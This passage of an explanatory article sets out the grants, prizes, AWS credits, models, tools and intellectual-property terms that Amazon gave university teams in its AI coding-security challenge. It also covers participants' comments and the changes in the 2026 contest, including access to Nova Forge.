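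Under the rules, teams also had to book their own flights and hotels for the Seattle bootcamp and pay for them from the grant. Amazon's FAQ mentioned only the "uncovered costs" of the bootcamp and any summit, so Amazon may have paid for some of the travel. For later events, Amazon kept the option of reimbursing finalists for economy-class flights and providing hotel rooms. Advisors had to get approval before spending the grant on anything else, according to the FAQ.

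The support was for two students, but Purdue's team had nine and Lisbon's had eight, so most of them must have shared the money or relied on other funding. Amazon allowed outside funding if the team disclosed it, along with any conditions attached, by the end of the tournaments.

Paying in instalments also gave Amazon some leverage, because it no longer owed a university the rest of the grant if the team withdrew or broke the rules. The rules don't cover repayment of money already received, but the separate agreements that universities signed may have.

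Amazon's promise to pay the teams is better documented than the payments. In March 2025, Czech Technical University in Prague (2025) announced that each team "will receive" the grant, which repeats Amazon's terms but doesn't confirm a payment. After the finals, Amazon Science wrote that all ten teams had received it. The clearest statement from a recipient is in *RedCoder* (2025), the paper by the attacking team from the University of California, Davis. The team wrote that the challenge had "directly supported" the work and named six "sponsored team members": Wenjie Jacky Mo, Qin Liu, Xiaofei Wen, Dongwon Jung, Hadi Askari and Muhao Chen. This confirms the support but not the amount or the dates. A university's grant records would be the best evidence of those.

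### Prize money

The prizes were separate from the grants. On each side, the first-place team won $250,000 and the second-place team won $100,000, for a total of $700,000 across both sides. The prize money went to the students, and their university and advisor had no claim to it.

| Team | Grant to the university | Prize for the students | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PurpCorn-PLAN (Illinois) | $250,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
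| PurCL (Purdue) | $250,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| AlquistCoder (Prague) | $250,000 | $100,000 | $350,000 |
| RedTWIZ (Lisbon) | $250,000 | $100,000 | $350,000 |
| Each of the other six | $250,000 | – | $250,000 |

Amazon's rules required teams to split prize money equally, before tax, among members who had stayed full-time students in good standing throughout. If the published line-ups didn't change, RedTWIZ's eight students would have received $12,500 each, and PurCL's nine winners about $27,778 each. Advisors could ask to add or remove members until 20 April 2025, and a student who joined that spring was apparently due the same share as the team's leader.

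The Prague team's split is harder to work out. In its announcement, Czech Technical University in Prague names six members besides the advisors, which would mean about $16,667 each. But it describes the team as "staff and students", and only students could share the prize. If one of the six was not a full-time student, the other five would have received $20,000 each. The university also names Sebastian Garcia as an advisor, alongside Jan Šedivý.

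### AWS credits and the $5 million total

Every team also got monthly AWS credits, which reduce a customer's bill. The teams needed them because each hosted its bot in its own AWS account and had to train it, test it and run it through thousands of conversations. Amazon reserved the right to set "reasonable limitations" on the free services. It gives no dollar value per team in its rules, FAQ or announcements. In the call for the 2026 contest, which ACL circulated, Amazon described the monthly credits as "substantial" but again gave no figure.

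If Amazon followed its own rules, each team's university received a grant of the full $250,000, and the team received free AWS services on top of that. The FAQ also promises the credits "in addition". Some accounts are less clear. In the winners' announcement, Amazon Science wrote that each team had received "$250,000 in sponsorship and AWS credits", which could mean that the credits were part of the $250,000.

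The only clue to their value is a total. When it announced the teams in 2025, Amazon put its investment in them at more than $5 million, including stipends, prizes and AWS credits. Two of the three parts are known:

Grants: 10 × $250,000 = $2,500,000

Prizes: $700,000

Remainder: $5,000,000 − $3,200,000 = $1,800,000

If Amazon's total is right, it put at least $1.8 million into the teams beyond the grants and prizes, an average of at least $180,000 per team, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of that was credits. Amazon wrote "including", so the total may also cover things such as travel, staff time or the security experts who judged conversations. The teams may not have received equal credits either, since training an assistant and running an attack bot are different jobs. It's also unclear whether Amazon counted the credits at the price a customer would pay or at what they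 cost Amazon, and whether it included unused credits. Amazon gave the total while the tournaments were still under way, so it was at least partly a budget.

### Help in kind

Amazon gave the defending teams the Prize LLM, a model it had trained from scratch on 3.5 trillion tokens of text and code, using 324 cloud servers equipped with Trainium, its own AI chip. The red teams did not receive the model and could reach it only by talking to the defenders' assistants. Amazon didn't use a public model because the attackers would soon have recognised it, downloaded a copy and studied its weaknesses.

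Teams trained their versions on Trainium servers with 16 chips each. Amazon reserved capacity for them, so they didn't have to compete with paying customers for machines. It also supplied training software called MegaSFT, with scripts and step-by-step instructions. Researchers write much of their training code for Nvidia's chips, so without this help the students might have spent weeks getting their programs to run.

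Amazon gave the teams CoBot, a toolkit for building bots that dates from its Alexa contests, and a simple working bot for each side. Columbia's students added support for vLLM, a popular program for running language models quickly, and Amazon included their work in the toolkit.

Amazon held several practice runs before each tournament and then sent teams the conversation logs, error logs, usefulness scores and CodeGuru reports. Teams could also run CodeGuru on their own files. After the official rounds they received the same kinds of data, and a leaderboard once the human experts had finished judging. The data was good training material for a defender because it contained real attempts by five rival systems to break the defender's own assistant.

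Teams also got help from Amazon's scientists and engineers, who taught at the bootcamp, reviewed each team's approach near the beginning and end of the contest, and held office hours every two weeks. Students could reach them by Slack and email between sessions. Amazon gave the teams a subscription to AWS Premium Support, its paid technical help, as well.

### What the teams owed Amazon

Each team had to submit a technical article by the first day of the third tournament, with enough detail for other researchers to repeat the work. A team that didn't submit one could not reach the finals. All ten teams submitted articles, which Amazon published in the contest's proceedings.

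However, the articles could not contain Amazon's confidential material, which limits how far anyone can repeat the work. A reader can follow a defender's training recipe but can't obtain the Prize LLM to apply it to.

Teams could publish other papers only with Amazon's written approval. They had to send each paper to Amazon at least two weeks before the submission deadline and make any changes it requested to protect "confidential or other sensitive information". "Other sensitive information" is vague enough that a sponsor might apply it to embarrassing results, but there is no sign that Amazon did. It published Columbia's paper in the proceedings even though the students had found that CodeGuru, an Amazon product, missed security flaws. The Davis team thanked Amazon for its feedback on *RedCoder*, which suggests that the review could also be helpful.

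The terms on ownership were more one-sided:

| Material | Owner | What the other side could do |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own system | Team or university | Amazon could use, change and sell it |
| Models, data and tools from Amazon | Amazon | The team could use them only for the contest |
| Everything the systems generated during the contest | Amazon | The team could use it only to improve its entry |

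Amazon's FAQ listed "IP ownership" as a benefit of taking part. Students did own their work, but the rules limited this benefit by giving Amazon and its affiliates a permanent, irrevocable, worldwide, royalty-free licence to anything students developed or submitted for the contest. The licence covered software, ideas and inventions, including those described in the technical articles. Students also had to hand over their source code and algorithms if Amazon asked. The licence was not exclusive, so a team could still start a company with its methods or license them to one of Amazon's competitors.

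Defending teams had even weaker ownership, because each finished assistant was a modified Prize LLM. Each team owned its additions, but Amazon owned the underlying model and could demand the return or destruction of any non-public material. Attacking teams could keep more, since they could build their systems from open models, but Amazon owned the attack conversations their bots produced during the contest.

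The students also had to guarantee that they held all the rights they were licensing. They might not have held them all, because many universities claim ownership of work done with their funding or equipment, and the rules allow for the university to own the system. Students would have been wise to check with their university before entering.

Amazon expected to use the results. Rohit Prasad, then head of its artificial general intelligence division, said after the finals that the students' strategies would "directly inform" how the company built its models. Eric Docktor, a security chief at Amazon, said the teams' ideas would improve the security of its AI systems.

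### What participants thought of the deal

The participants who commented publicly were enthusiastic, mostly about the computing resources. Atharva Naik of Carnegie Mellon said his team was trying things that would be "very hard on an academic budget". Ondřej Kobza of the Prague team was impressed to get "instant access" to Trainium chips, which he said a small Czech university couldn't otherwise offer. Ruoxi Jia, Virginia Tech's advisor, called the access to resources and real-world scenarios "unprecedented".

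Amazon published all three comments while it was funding the speakers' teams, and it presumably chose the ones it liked. But Naik's and Kobza's remarks are specific and fit what is known about the reserved chips, so there is little reason to doubt them.

Academics already had access to small coding models at least as good as the Prize LLM. In Amazon's own comparison, the Prize LLM scored 78.0 on the HumanEval programming test. Two similar-sized models that anyone could download, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, scored 69.5 and 88.4. Gang Wang, the winning defenders' advisor, was therefore less convincing when he told Amazon Science that most academic teams "simply don't have access to models of this caliber" than when he added that they lacked the infrastructure to test attacks and defences at scale.

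Amazon's researchers told Jia that they wanted the simplest solution that was robust and easy to fix, which she said had changed her research philosophy "a little bit". She meant it as praise, but it also shows how a sponsor can influence academic work without editing the papers.

Whether the deal was fair depends partly on which participant is considered. A university got a fairly ordinary research grant, and its advisor got a month's salary and several months of unusual data. The students on the six teams that won no prize gave Amazon the same licence as the winners did, and those outside the two funded positions may have received no money from the contest. They did get training, published work and contact with a large employer in their field, which may be worth more to a doctoral student than a share of the grant.

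### The 2026 terms

Amazon is offering the same money in the second contest, with a $250,000 grant subject to a 35% cap on fees, support for two students and a month of the advisor's salary, and $700,000 in prizes. In the 2026 rules, Amazon now asks teams to put the grant towards "uncovered costs" of the bootcamp, a phrase that appeared in the earlier FAQ. Amazon has kept its broad licence and can now also request datasets, which matters because several of the 2025 defenders had put much of their effort into training data.

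The main change is access to Nova Forge, Amazon's service for building customised versions of its Nova models, which it calls "Novellas". In the first contest, defenders received one finished 8-billion-parameter model. Teams can now start from checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of its training, and mix in their own data from there. They can also build simulated environments to train the model in, and train smaller, cheaper models on examples from larger ones.

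Michael Johnston, who oversees the challenge, said that researchers previously had three poor options: adjust a closed model in limited ways, work on an open one and risk damaging its abilities, or raise a large sum to build one from scratch. Ismini Lourentzou, a professor at Illinois, said that her team was now "participating in the training process itself".

Red teams also have access this time. Dongwon Lee, who advises Penn State's red team, told Fetzer that the chance to work with "real-world Amazon datasets and production-level AI systems" made the contest especially meaningful. His comment appeared in a university publication, not on Amazon's site, though Penn State also receives the money. Czech Technical University in Prague also highlighted Nova Forge when it announced its team's return.

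According to *Amazon Steps Forward*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Nova Forge costs $100,000 a year. That is the commercial price, and adding it to each team's $250,000 as though it were cash would be a mistake, because giving ten student teams access to an existing service probably costs Amazon far less, and a university might never have bought it. Amazon did not give a total for its investment in the 2026 teams when it announced them, so the rough calculation for the first contest can't be repeated for the second.

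Nova Forge also makes ownership more important. Under the rules, Amazon still owns its models even when a team builds them into its own system. A team that spends most of a year on a Novella will own the methods and data it contributed, but probably can't keep using the model after the contest without Amazon's permission.
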